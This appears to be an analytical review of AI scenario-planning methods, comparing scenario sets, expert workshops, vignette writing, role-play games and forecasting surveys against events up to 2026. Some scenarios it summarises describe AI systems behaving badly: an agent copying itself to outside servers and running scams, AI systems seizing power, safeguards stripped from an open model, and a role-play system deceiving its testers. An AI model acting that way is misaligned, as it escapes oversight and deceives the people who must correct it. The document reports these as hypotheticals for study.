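| Plateau | Training data runs short, investment falls, and small local models spread | "A bright winter": a giant training run disappoints and AI shares crash, but cheap, useful tools remain (2029) | "Decentralised mayhem": the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar open model, and hackers strip out its safeguards (2029) |
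| Big AI | A few American companies sell capable agents, and Washington moves against open models | "The agent economy": a European company catches up and users have a choice (2028) | "Silicon blackmail": five firms dominate and American companies suspend services in the EU (2028) |
| Diplomacy | An AI agent copies itself to outside servers and makes about $140,000 from scams and theft, which pushes governments into talks | "Licensed utopia": researchers learn to control advanced AI, and a treaty licenses and taxes its developers (2032) | "Unstable pause": safety research lags, and an American–Chinese limit on releases starts to give way (2031) |
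| Arms race | The US and China run secret state projects, and China steals American models | "Hot war": China invades Taiwan, and largely automated forces fight over it (2028) | "Multipolar world": a nuclear standoff ends in a fragile truce with outside inspectors (2029) |
| Take-off | AI takes over AI research and by 2030 runs whole organisations | "The cognitive revolution": people live in abundance but no longer steer events (2032) | "Loss of control": AI systems with conflicting goals seize power and build a common successor (2032, with an epilogue in 2196) |

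This set covers a much wider range of political situations than the British one, and it fills several of the gaps above. In "Licensed utopia", AI far exceeds human ability, researchers can control it, and dozens of countries including China have signed a treaty. In "Take-off", a Chinese developer lets anyone download superintelligent models. Some futures combine very capable AI with little use of it. In "Unstable pause", for example, a company has a system as good as specialist scientists in most fields, but an international agreement prevents it from selling access.

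In those futures, though, governments hold AI back. Neither set has a future in which anyone can buy excellent AI but old software, legal worries or managers who don't want to change how they work stop most organisations from making much use of it.

The European set also has only one ending, out of ten, in which a stall in AI progress lasts. The two endings of "Plateau" depend on whether one enormous training run succeeds in 2027. In "Decentralised mayhem" it succeeds and progress resumes, while in "A bright winter" it fails and the stall continues. A policymaker who suspects that AI is overhyped can therefore use only one ending, while one who worries about conflict between the US and China can use several.

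### Choosing scenarios as a diversity problem

Both teams picked their final scenarios by judgement. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) proposed having a computer pick them instead. It treated the choice as what planning researchers call a diversity problem, which means finding a set of plans that differ from one another in a way the user has defined.

The analyst first describes the present, the actors and what each actor wants. The analyst then lists possible events, the conditions each one needs and the changes it causes. A few factors serve as drivers, and their values at the end of a story are its outcome. Finally, the analyst sets the maximum number of events a story may contain.

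The program searches for stories, or chains of events, that pass four tests. A story must be consistent, meaning it contains no contradictory states, and plausible, meaning actors act for reasons and events connect. It must also be relevant, meaning something the organisation cares about has changed by the end, and challenging, meaning the outcome differs from what the organisation expects. The program returns one passing story for each different outcome.

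The researchers illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's oil problem, using events modelled on the 1973 embargo. Two drivers, whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether the Middle East is at war, give four possible outcomes. Shell expected a united cartel and peace, so the program excludes that outcome. With a limit of three events per story, it finds two stories. In the first, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the second, the cartel splits and the importing economy grows. The remaining outcome, a divided cartel and a war, takes four events to reach, so the program finds it only if the analyst allows a longer story.

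In a larger test, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs of countries was a driver with two values, at war or not, which gives 32,768 possible outcomes. Limited to five events, the program reached eight of these outcomes, which involved wars between five pairs. Three of those pairs went to war in the next five years (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs did.

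The result is better than chance, since five pairs drawn at random would include all three about 2 per cent of the time. But the researchers built the model in 2026, knowing what had happened, and they don't present the result as a standalone test. Many analysts in 2021 would have named the same rivalries. The number of futures also depends on how many events are allowed, rising from five with four events to eleven with seven.

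In a second case study, on shipping routes, the model of the Panama Canal had no event for moving cargo by rail, which the shipping company Maersk did during the drought that began in 2023. The program could search only events that someone had thought to include, and it would have the same limit if someone used it for AI.

The rule for what counts as different treats two stories with the same outcome as one, however differently they unfold, so the program would not include a second path to "Take-Off". But a small difference on one driver counts as much as a large difference on all of them, so all five British scenarios are distinct, whatever the distances between them in the table.

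A team could combine the two ideas and use a computer to find the scenarios that are furthest apart. Using only scores of 1 and 5, it could choose five profiles on the British axes with every pair at least 12 points apart, whereas the closest pair in the published set is 8 points apart. Some of those profiles would probably be absurd, such as very weak AI that has replaced most office workers. Spread is only useful among believable futures, so experts would still have to judge which profiles are believable.

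### Three other sets

The OECD, the World Economic Forum and RAND have published scenario sets that vary different factors. The OECD set, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (February 2026), concentrates on the technology itself. Its four scenarios range from stalled to accelerated progress, and it describes them using the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability. The set is meant as a baseline that others can use to work out the effects on society.

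The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines advances in AI with trends in talent. It draws on the Forum's community of chief strategy officers and other experts, and is written for people who make corporate strategy and investment decisions.

RAND's set starts at a much later stage of AI development. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, presents eight scenarios about who gains power from AGI. A summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI and America's rivals benefit, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt development.

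| Set | Horizon | Futures | What varies | What stays fixed or outside the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | 2030, with notes on 2040 | 5 | Six uncertainties, from capability to cooperation | The UK government takes no new action |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2028 to 2032 | 5, with 10 endings | Pace of progress, concentration of development, and a turning point in each story | The US and China remain the leading AI powers |
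| OECD | 2030 | 4 | Pace of AI progress | Wider impacts, left for later analysis |
| World Economic Forum | 2030 | 4 | AI advances and talent trends | Control of frontier AI is not one of the two main factors |
| Pavel and colleagues | The development of AGI | 8 | How centralised development is, and who gains from it | AGI is within reach |

The number of futures in a set is a poor guide to how wide a range it covers. RAND's set has the most, but the three in the summary all fall in the upper part of the OECD's range, since even the halt results from an accident rather than a technical limit. The OECD's set has half as many and includes a stall, but its futures differ along only one dimension. The Forum's set is useful for judging whether a retraining programme would hold up, and RAND's for defence planning, but neither would help much with the other task.

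All five also cover similar factors, varying the technology, the economy and the balance of power between states. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its factors don't explicitly cover effects on society such as loneliness, inequality and job satisfaction, and suggests that policymakers develop these themselves.

### The slow futures against the events of 2026

Enough time has passed to check some of the low-end scenarios against events. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues published the CFG scenarios as a paper, *Advanced AI*, in July 2025. The stories begin in the middle of that year, so about eighteen months of the period covered by "Plateau" have now passed.

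AI progress has sped up, whereas in "Plateau" it has flattened by late 2026. The evaluation organisation METR tracked the length of task, in skilled human working time, that AI models complete half the time (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). On its largely software-based tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers can be checked. "Plateau" assumes that agents lose track during long pieces of work, which is no longer true for this kind of task.

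The assumption that investment would dry up has also failed. By late October 2026, five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, but the commitments are still large.

The explanation for the stall also looks doubtful. In "Plateau", companies train their largest public models with well over 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026 but gain little because they have run out of good data. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (December 2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Most of the improvement had come from better algorithms.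 For one leading developer, then, the story predicted too much computing power and too little progress from it.

The slow-progress scenarios at the low end of the British set are harder to test, because they are set in 2030 and the slowdown comes after 2028. Even so, AI has already passed some of their limits. In these scenarios, AI supports scientific advances but is poor at producing new insights. In mathematics, AI passed that point in 2026. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the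 whole period from 1992 to 2025.

The UK Government Office for Science lists the fields in which AI outperforms experts at each level of progress. Mathematics is on the list for continued progress but not the one for slow progress. AI's performance in mathematics at the end of 2026 already resembles the middle of the office's range for 2030.

The slow-progress scenarios have a second problem. In them, AI can complete technical tasks by 2030 that would take an experienced person days, compared with a month or longer in the middle scenarios. At METR's rate of doubling, task length would grow from 27 hours to a working month of 160 hours in about nine months, around August 2027. Even at the older rate quoted in the British report, a doubling every seven months, this would take about 18 months, until May 2028. Progress can't continue until after 2028 and also stop at tasks lasting days, at least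 in software and similar fields. To remain usable, "Slow Burn" would need an earlier slowdown or a higher level at which AI stalls.

The same reasoning applies to the OECD's lowest scenario, in which progress stalls. If that means capabilities stay roughly where they were in February 2026, the scenario has already proved wrong, but a stall that starts in 2027 is still possible.

Several other low-end assumptions remain open:

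- **Reliability.** OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks handed to them without help. That fits the British picture of AI that speeds up AI research but still needs people to step in.
- **Basic errors.** In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models questions that people find easy. The best five answered at least 96 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeats and small changes of wording.
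- **Open-ended work.** Mathematical proofs and computer programs can be checked automatically. Negotiation, strategy and experimental science mostly can't, and success in the first group doesn't settle how AI will do in the second.

In one respect, 2026 looked more like CFG's fastest scenario, "Take-off", than its slowest. In "Take-off", AI agents have doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement at the leading American companies by mid-2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is only a loose match, because the two figures measure different things and METR's covers one company, but it suggests that planners shouldn't treat "Take-off"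 as a remote possibility.

Of the low-end assumptions, slow adoption has held up best. The Government Office for Science reports that only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did. If AI keeps improving as it has and firms keep adopting it slowly, Britain will be heading for the combination that neither set contains. A department that wants to test its policies against that future will have to write the scenario itself.

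## Workshops in which experts respond to vignettes or write their own

In some workshops, the organisers write vignettes and ask experts what they think of them, which gives everyone the same starting point. In others, the experts write their own vignettes, so the organisers also learn which events the experts think such a story should include.

### Threshold 2030

In October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters spent two days in Boston discussing how AI might affect the economy by 2030. The hosts of the conference, Threshold 2030, were the research group Convergence Analysis and Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, paid part of the cost. As Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2025) recount in *Conference Report*, the attendees received three vignettes about AI in 2030:

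- **Scenario 1.** AI systems are better versions of the language models of 2024. They still mostly wait for instructions and don't act independently.
- **Scenario 2.** AI beats people at 95 per cent of well-defined tasks, but it is worse at combining tasks, handling several responsibilities and dealing with other people. It still needs oversight.
- **Scenario 3.** AI matches or beats people at every kind of cognitive work and could replace them in nearly all jobs.

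The vignettes describe what AI can do and include almost nothing about the economy. This is sensible, because experts can't reveal their beliefs about economic effects that the organisers have already specified. The British "Transformation Economy" scenario, for example, sets unemployment at recession levels, so it would be of little use for asking economists how very capable AI would affect jobs. The third Boston vignette has nearly the same problem, because its AI can act as a "drop-in" replacement for most workers, which is already much of the answer about employment.

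On the first day the attendees wrote separately about all three vignettes, an exercise the organisers called worldbuilding, and produced more than 100 pages. In Scenario 1 they described modest unemployment and falling pay in creative industries. In Scenario 3 they described unemployment reaching 40 per cent and governments introducing a universal basic income. They also imagined AI systems drafting most political programmes, and people losing their sense of purpose along with their jobs.

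Unlike group discussion, writing separately prevents a confident economist from persuading the others before they have written down their own views. But Cheng and colleagues condensed the pages into eight themes and attribute views to "most attendees" or "a plurality" without giving counts, so readers can't tell whether the 40 per cent came from one person or fifteen.

The figure may not refer to all workers. *Threshold 2030*, a blog post about the conference, quotes an attendee who thought unemployment could reach 40 per cent "in white-collar jobs". If a third of a country's workers had such jobs and unemployment among everyone else stayed at 5 per cent, the overall rate would be about 17 per cent, which would still be a severe crisis but is less than half of the headline figure.

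### The gap between the stories and the forecasts

The same people also answered ten forecasting questions on the Metaculus website, using their own expectations about AI instead of the vignettes. They expected modest changes by 2030, with 6 per cent more physicians than in 2024, 9 per cent fewer programmers, and a 2 per cent rise in global unemployment.

Cheng and colleagues do not say whether that 2 per cent rise is relative or in percentage points. World unemployment was 5 per cent in 2024, according to UN DESA's *Economic recovery is losing steam, new ILO report says*, so a relative rise would take it to only 5.1 per cent, while a rise of two percentage points would take it to 7 per cent. The second reading is probably closer, because the blog post gives the conference's median forecast as 6.39 per cent, a rise of about 1.4 percentage points. A public version of the question, Metaculus'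 *What will the total world unemployment rate be in 2030?* (2024), has an estimate of 6.44 per cent from 24 forecasters.

The attendees wrote stories in which unemployment was 40 per cent in 2030, but they forecast about 6.4 per cent for that year. The two figures can be consistent because the stories assumed that Scenario 3 had come true. The forecasts were unconditional, so they reflected everything the attendees believed, including any doubt that AI would get that far by 2030.

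Suppose a forecaster expects 40 per cent unemployment if Scenario 3 happens and 5 per cent if it doesn't. If the forecast of 6.4 per cent is an average over both possibilities, weighted by probability, the forecaster must give Scenario 3 only a 4 per cent chance.

The answer changes completely if 6.4 per cent is the forecaster's median, the value that unemployment is equally likely to be above or below. A forecaster could give Scenario 3 a 30 per cent chance and otherwise expect unemployment to be anywhere between 5 and 7 per cent, with every value equally likely. The median would then be about 6.4 per cent. A median hardly depends on how bad the worst outcomes are, so a forecaster can give a low median and still see a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

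Cheng and colleagues conclude instead that attendees expected AI to spread slowly through the economy even if its capabilities advanced rapidly. Some of the written stories describe old infrastructure and cautious institutions holding back the use of advanced AI, which supports this conclusion. But the low forecasts alone don't support it, because an attendee who thought AI would stay close to Scenario 1 would also have forecast little change in unemployment, even with no view on how firms would respond to Scenario 3.

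To find out, the organisers could have asked each attendee for three more numbers:

1. The probability that AI reaches the level of Scenario 3 by a stated date, such as the end of 2027.
2. World unemployment in 2030 if it does.
3. World unemployment in 2030 if it doesn't.

The date matters because the vignette describes AI in 2030 but doesn't specify when it became so capable, and firms can replace far more workers in three years than in three months. With the three numbers, organisers could distinguish attendees who doubt the technology from those who doubt that firms will use it. They could also check whether each attendee's numbers are consistent. Someone who answers 30 per cent, 40 per cent and 5 per cent should expect average unemployment of 15.5 per cent, so their answers would be inconsistent if they also gave 6.4 per cent as their average.

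Other projects have since asked conditional questions of this kind. They include the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and Metaculus's tracker of AI and jobs, announced in *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*.

Two years after the conference, the cautious forecast looks reasonable for unemployment. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, projects a world rate of about 4.9 per cent for 2026 (Lennon, 2026, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*). The first vignette, however, is already out of date, because its AI doesn't act independently, while public models now complete long software tasks on their own. The same 30 people would probably give Scenario 3 a different probability now, but the organisers didn't ask for one the first time, so the change couldn't be measured.

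### Causal diagrams and debates

On the second day the attendees each chose one of five groups, and each group drew a causal diagram linking measurable things to an economic outcome. One chain, for example, might run from the rules on testing AI-designed drugs, through the median length of a clinical trial in 2030, to productivity across the economy. If trials are no shorter in 2030, either the rules haven't changed or the first link was wrong, and an observer can look up which.

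The group studying how AI spreads thought that the share of cognitive work done by AI would depend mainly on access, regulation, implementation and cost. Another group studied inequality using the Palma ratio, the income share of the richest 10 per cent divided by that of the poorest 40 per cent. It worked through the example of self-driving taxis, in which drivers lose work, some people find jobs maintaining the vehicles, and ownership of the fleets becomes more concentrated.

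These groups did make some forecasts that assumed Scenario 3 had come true, but they chose their own measures, which differed from those in the attendees' unconditional forecasts. Forecasts of the same measure with and without the scenario would have shown how much difference the attendees thought it would make.

The debates were about the labour share, the part of economic output that goes to workers as pay rather than to the owners of capital. One side had to argue that it would rise by 2030, and said that AI would spread slowly and make workers more productive. The other had to argue that it would fall by then, and said that AI was starting to replace workers instead of helping them, pointing to call centres and content creation.

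Most attendees ended up expecting little change, partly because the labour share had stayed fairly flat through earlier upheavals such as the arrival of the internet. RyanBeck (2024) wrote a question for the conference, *What will the global labor share of gross domestic product be in 2030?*, for which the estimate from 21 forecasters is 50.7 per cent. Because a debate can bring out arguments that nobody in the room believes, it is a good way to collect arguments but a poor way to find out what people think. The drift towards agreement is also hard to interpret, since people may have been persuaded or just reluctant to stand out.

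The attendees also wrote more than 80 new forecasting questions and picked the ones they thought most important to track. These included questions on world unemployment and the labour share, two measures in which they forecast little change.

### Four scenarios and a list of policies

An earlier workshop connected its scenarios to forecasts more closely. In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day event called AI Pathways to find policies that would reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI that its developers can't control. Will Aldred wrote the report for Metaculus.

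The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that varied in how suddenly AI becomes very powerful, whether one developer or several lead, and whether companies and countries cooperate or compete. Experts then listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. For the top twenty or so, the organisers and experts identified relevant American policies and agreements between AI companies, and drew up forecasting questions. Finally, small teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters answered the questions.

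This approach gives officials a list of the developments that would lead to a given story. They can monitor those developments and perhaps prevent them, whereas a story such as "competition gets out of hand" is hard to act on by itself. One set of questions concerned controls on AI hardware. The median chance of more than ten organisations being at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51 per cent in one case and 68 per cent in the other, presumably with and without the controls respectively. The difference is an estimate of the policy's effect, which the Boston exercise did not provide.

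The weakness is the small sample. About 20 people took part, and on average only five or six answered each question. If five forecasters give 30, 40, 51, 75 and 80 per cent, the median is 51, but without the middle forecaster it would be 57.5. Much of a 17-point difference between two such medians could therefore be due to who took part. Aldred warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.

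The teams also wrote stories to fill out the scenarios. In one, about a lasting pause in AI development, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. The next year, terrorists use a similarly capable model to break into politicians' email and security cameras, collect material for blackmail and forge more of it. Resignations, suicides and an assassination follow. The public outcry leads to a treaty that bans training runs above about 10²⁸ operations.

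The story shows the conditions its writers thought a pause would need: only a few organisations can build the most advanced systems, authorities can track AI chips and shut them down remotely, and China signs the treaty in return for access to chips. In the story, China is at least five years behind the leaders and still has nothing as good as GPT-4. This was no longer true by early 2025, when Chinese developers were releasing competitive models. Someone who still favours a pause could use these conditions as a checklist and ask how a treaty would work with China as a near equal.

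The blackmail plot also illustrates a danger in using stories. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, surveyed ways of studying the future of AI and warned that fiction has to entertain, which pulls writers towards extremes. An assassination makes the pause easier to imagine than years of committee work would, but it is less clear that it makes the pause more likely.

### Six imaginary news services

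The Boston and AI Pathways scenarios covered whole economies and countries, while those in a Finnish study covered only how AI might change the way people follow the news. In that study, *Generative AI and News Consumption* (Kiskola, Rydenfelt and colleagues, 2025), experts responded to design fictions, which are short stories and pictures about products that don't exist.

Two brainstorming workshops and further work by the first author produced 43 ideas. The team turned these into 12 fictions and cut them to six:

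- Zenith, a cheerful AI companion that passes on the news like a friend.
- NewsComics, which turns news articles into personalised comics for children.
- Discover, an app that adds background and reviews to each article.
- NewsLens, which rewrites articles to suit the reader's political and religious views.
- Together, a television that recognises who is in the room and creates a newsreader they will all like.
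- Forms, which converts articles into other formats and can imitate famous people commenting on them.

Four outside experts spent two to three hours each answering questions about the fictions. They then joined four members of the design team in workshops lasting four hours.

The small scale produced unusually specific objections. One expert asked whether Zenith would tell people to close their windows after an accident at a power plant. Another imagined NewsLens putting a headscarf on someone in every picture because of a crude stereotype of Islam. A third pointed out the television in Together would learn who lives with whom and who no longer does. Economists would be unlikely to think of any of these if their vignette specified only that AI outperforms people at all cognitive work.

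The facilitator also asked how the world would have to change for each fiction to be realistic, which is a good way to draw out hidden assumptions. The experts replied that viewers of Together would have to be much more relaxed about surveillance than people are now, and stop minding whether a newsreader is human. Someone who thinks neither change is likely has a reason to doubt the product even if the technology works perfectly.

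The study can't measure the balance of expert opinion. The design team made the fictions uncomfortable on purpose, and one workshop question asked why the products might be inappropriate or inadequate. Most of the eight experts were social scientists, many with a record of critical research on technology, and four had helped to create the fictions. It would have been surprising if they had mostly approved. All eight also co-authored the paper, which probably made the criticisms more accurate but left nobody outside the project to disagree with the interpretation.

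Vague material can also lead a group to argue about the premise. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, a report on a workshop about a hypothetical AI tool for detecting disease, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) observed that giving participants defined roles and detailed constraints reduced unproductive "what if" debates. They had no comparison group, but the observation fits the Boston case, where one sentence about when the AI arrived would have prevented such a debate.

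### When the experts write

When organisers supply the vignettes, they choose the subject. An economist at Threshold 2030 who thought the main danger was a war over chip factories could have mentioned it, but none of the three vignettes was about that. Experts who write their own stories can choose which events to include.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, organised workshops of this kind in 2021. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) sets out the plan for one in June, which Kokotajlo ran online over two days with Katja Grace. Participants wrote plausible histories of the future, criticised the implausible parts of each other's, revised their own and repeated the process. They didn't need literary talent or realistic views to start with, and people who preferred not to write could attend just to criticise.

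In an invented example, a participant's first draft has twenty countries promising in 2029 not to build AI agents. A critic asks why they would do that when companies are earning billions from agents. In the second draft, an agent has emptied the accounts of a large bank, and the twenty countries act together because their banks are all exposed. Another critic asks how anyone would notice a country breaking its promise. The participant can't think of an inspection system that would work on rented computers abroad, and so changes the ending to have the agreement collapse after a year.

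The writer of this story began with a belief that countries could agree to stop, and discovered that the belief depends on a method of inspection. A survey asking only for the probability of a treaty would have missed this. The first stated purpose of AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) was to check whether abstract views about AI could be made into plausible concrete stories. The group especially wanted to test stories of human extinction and stories in which a proposed safety plan works.

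The finished vignette shows only part of what the procedure reveals. A reader sees a treaty collapse, but not the critic's question or the earlier draft in which the treaty held. An organiser who wants to know what experts believe should therefore keep the drafts and comments, because the changes are often more informative than the final version.

The procedure AI Impacts proposed also has an odd stopping rule, which is to repeat the cycle until criticisms of a story's realism die down. They might die down because the story has become realistic, but also because the critics share the writer's assumptions or the session is ending. Ideally the critics would include people who disagree strongly with the writer, such as an official who has negotiated a treaty.

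The collection also does not show which futures experts consider most important. AI Impacts hoped that concrete stories would fill out the range of possible futures and reduce bias in how people think about them, but it had no systematic way of choosing which stories to write. If every participant writes about a sudden AI takeover, the collection will contain no stories of slow decline. The morphological methods used by the British and European teams at least show which combinations are missing.

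### Five stages to superintelligence

*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes how a later group of researchers and forecasters gave the writers more structure. They asked participants for a story in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Participants then reviewed and revised the stories in groups of three.

In the discussion, each reader imagined that a colleague's story had come true up to a certain stage. Given that, they estimated when ASI would arrive, the chance that humanity would lose power, and the chance of a good future.

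Suppose a reader starts with a median date of 2040 for ASI. If the first stage of another participant's story came true, the reader would still say 2040. After the second stage, in which AI takes over most of the work of AI research, the reader would say 2031, and after the third, 2030. The reader and the writer can then see that they disagree mainly about automated research, and focus their discussion on it. These are conditional forecasts, but the conditions come from a participant's story instead of the organisers' vignette.

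Twenty-three people filled in feedback forms, and nearly all of them thought the workshop was a good use of their time. In general they found the writing more valuable than the discussion. One organiser thought the main benefit of the workshop was that it made people do something they had already been meaning to do. But the forms measure satisfaction among people who had chosen to spend a day on this, and don't show whether anyone's forecasts became more accurate.

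Two people later ran a modified version for a student group, AISST. It had two hours of reading and discussion, then four hours alternating between silent writing and small groups. They dropped the questions about other participants' stories, which they thought was an improvement, and added forecasts for seven measures of AI performance. Seven was too many for the time available, and in hindsight they would have used about three.

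Participants may well enjoy writing their own stories more than estimating the date of superintelligence in someone else's. But without those estimates, the organiser is left with stories that no two people have compared on the same scale. The benchmark forecasts partly make up for this, since anyone could check them on 31 January 2025, the date they were for, but they don't show what the writers disagreed about.

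Only six participants agreed to share their stories publicly, three of them anonymously. Outsiders could still check some details in these stories, which a conversation about "much bigger models" would not have allowed. One reader calculated that 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at half capacity, would perform about 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. The reader compared this with estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra by the research group Epoch, which had ranged from 5 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵.

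### "What 2026 looks like"

The organisers of the five-stage workshop modelled it partly on "What 2026 looks like", a story that Kokotajlo wrote for the AI Impacts vignettes workshop and published in August 2021. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He aimed to describe the most plausible course of events he could in that much detail, so the story is closer to a forecast than most scenarios are.

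Several parts of the story have held up well. In its 2022, chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic, and ChatGPT appeared in November of that year. The largest training run in the story up to 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is at the lower end of Epoch's estimates for Gemini Ultra, a model announced in December 2023. When Kokotajlo was writing, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which was trained with less than a hundredth as many operations.

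Other predictions in the story were too slow or wrong. In the story, AI learns to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at a strong human level in 2022. Excitement about AI starts to fade in the story's 2024, whereas investment actually kept growing. The story correctly has AI assistants finally become useful in 2026, but it includes nothing like that year's actual wave of mathematical results.

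Some claims are hard to mark as right or wrong. In the story, AI-driven censorship and propaganda have divided the internet into separate political territories by 2026. A reader could call this correct because people with different politics use different platforms, or wrong because they can still read each other's posts. The organisers of the five-stage workshop listed qualitative forecasts like this one among the benefits of writing scenarios, but noted that these forecasts have disadvantages compared with questions that have a clear answer.

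Scoring the whole story, rather than citing a handful of examples, requires somebody to divide it into separate claims, and the score depends on how they do it. For example, "Chatbots are fun but erratic" could count as one success or two. The claims also depend on each other, because Kokotajlo wrote each year assuming that the previous one had happened. An early mistake or success in predicting how fast AI improves would therefore affect every later chapter.

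Even from an excellent score, readers would learn more about Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, than about the workshop. People remember only the vignettes that came close. A fair test of the method would score every vignette from the 2021 workshops and compare the results with forecasts the same people made without writing a story.

### Letting players' choices make the story

In a role-play exercise, players take the parts of governments, companies or other organisations. Their decisions make up the scenario, which nobody writes beforehand.

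A simple invented game shows how role-play can differ from a scenario written by one person. One player runs the American government, another the Chinese government, and two more run rival AI companies. In the first round, a company finds that its newest system sometimes deceives its testers. A writer working alone might have the company announce this, because a responsible company should. But the player running the company has just heard the rival boast about an early launch, and decides to keep quiet for one more round. The American government, unaware of the problem, gives the company a defence contract. By the third round the system is running military logistics, which none of the players had planned.

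The exercise recorded how a player behaved under pressure and with limited information. This is hard to learn from a questionnaire, where many people would say they would disclose the fault whether or not they would do so. The exercise also showed how two decisions that seemed reasonable to the players combined to produce a dangerous result.

Avin saw a need for realistic role-plays about AI that draw on evidence and several kinds of expertise, and judged that existing hobby games could have the same faults as fiction. This led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox described its development in a 2020 paper, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. The recommendation therefore comes from someone who went on to build such a game, though Avin openly acknowledged the drawbacks in the survey.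 Gaps in players' knowledge can slow or derail a game, and its quality depends heavily on the available expertise and the facilitator's skill.

The record of a game is also hard to interpret. The player who hid the fault may believe that real companies would do the same, may have been trying to win, or may have been bored. The facilitator decides what follows from each move, so the facilitator's beliefs about AI also affect the story. If the rules reward whoever builds the most powerful system first, a race is likely regardless of what the players believe about real governments.

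A single game produces one story but doesn't show how likely that story is. Running the game with several groups shows organisers which decisions recur. If nine groups out of ten end up in a race, the cause could be something the players share or something in the rules. Changing one rule and playing again would help to distinguish the two. For example, organisers could require companies to report every failed safety test to both governments. They could also recover some of what the role-play hides by briefly interviewing players after each game about what they would expect the real organisation to do.

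## Surveys that attach probabilities and forecasts to vignettes

The economists in Boston wrote about very capable AI without giving a probability that it would arrive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026, reports a later survey that asked for probabilities. Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities wrote three vignettes about AI in 2030. Respondents gave each vignette a probability, then forecast growth, employment and inequality, first using everything they believed and then assuming that a particular vignette had come true.

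The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them finished, about 3 per cent. Removing people who didn't meet the criteria left 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. The researchers also surveyed 38 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the American public. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to economists from under-represented groups.

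### Slow, moderate and rapid

The vignettes cover the same abilities at three levels. In shortened form, they are:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, but few new solutions to hard problems | Automated laboratories, with human assistants, quickly improve solar cells or fusion parts | Years of research take months or days |
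| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Nearly all freelance jobs that take up to 5 days | No freelance engineer can do better than AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Acting alone | Books a family holiday | Rearranges the holiday when flights are late, and runs projects lasting several days | Runs a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive |
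| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load one in any American home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

Karger and colleagues told respondents to judge what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts if at least one AI system has it, costs no more than a human professional working for the same time, and is about as reliable. Regulation or social norms could still keep the system out of use. An economist can therefore consider the rapid vignette likely and still forecast ordinary growth, because hospitals and law firms might take twenty years to change how they work.

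Few people expect every ability to advance at the same speed, so the researchers asked about the best overall match. Respondents imagined a panel of experts choosing the best-matching vignette at the end of 2030, and gave the probability that each vignette would be the panel's most common choice. On average, the economists assigned a probability of 38.6 per cent to slow progress, 47.4 per cent to moderate progress and 14.0 per cent to rapid progress.

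Just before answering, the economists read that an earlier group of experts had given average figures of about 30, 48 and 22 per cent for a similar question. The economists' own figures differed from the first group's on two of these and almost exactly matched the third. The match could be a coincidence, but leaving out the earlier figures would have prevented them from influencing the answers.

### How the forecasts fit together

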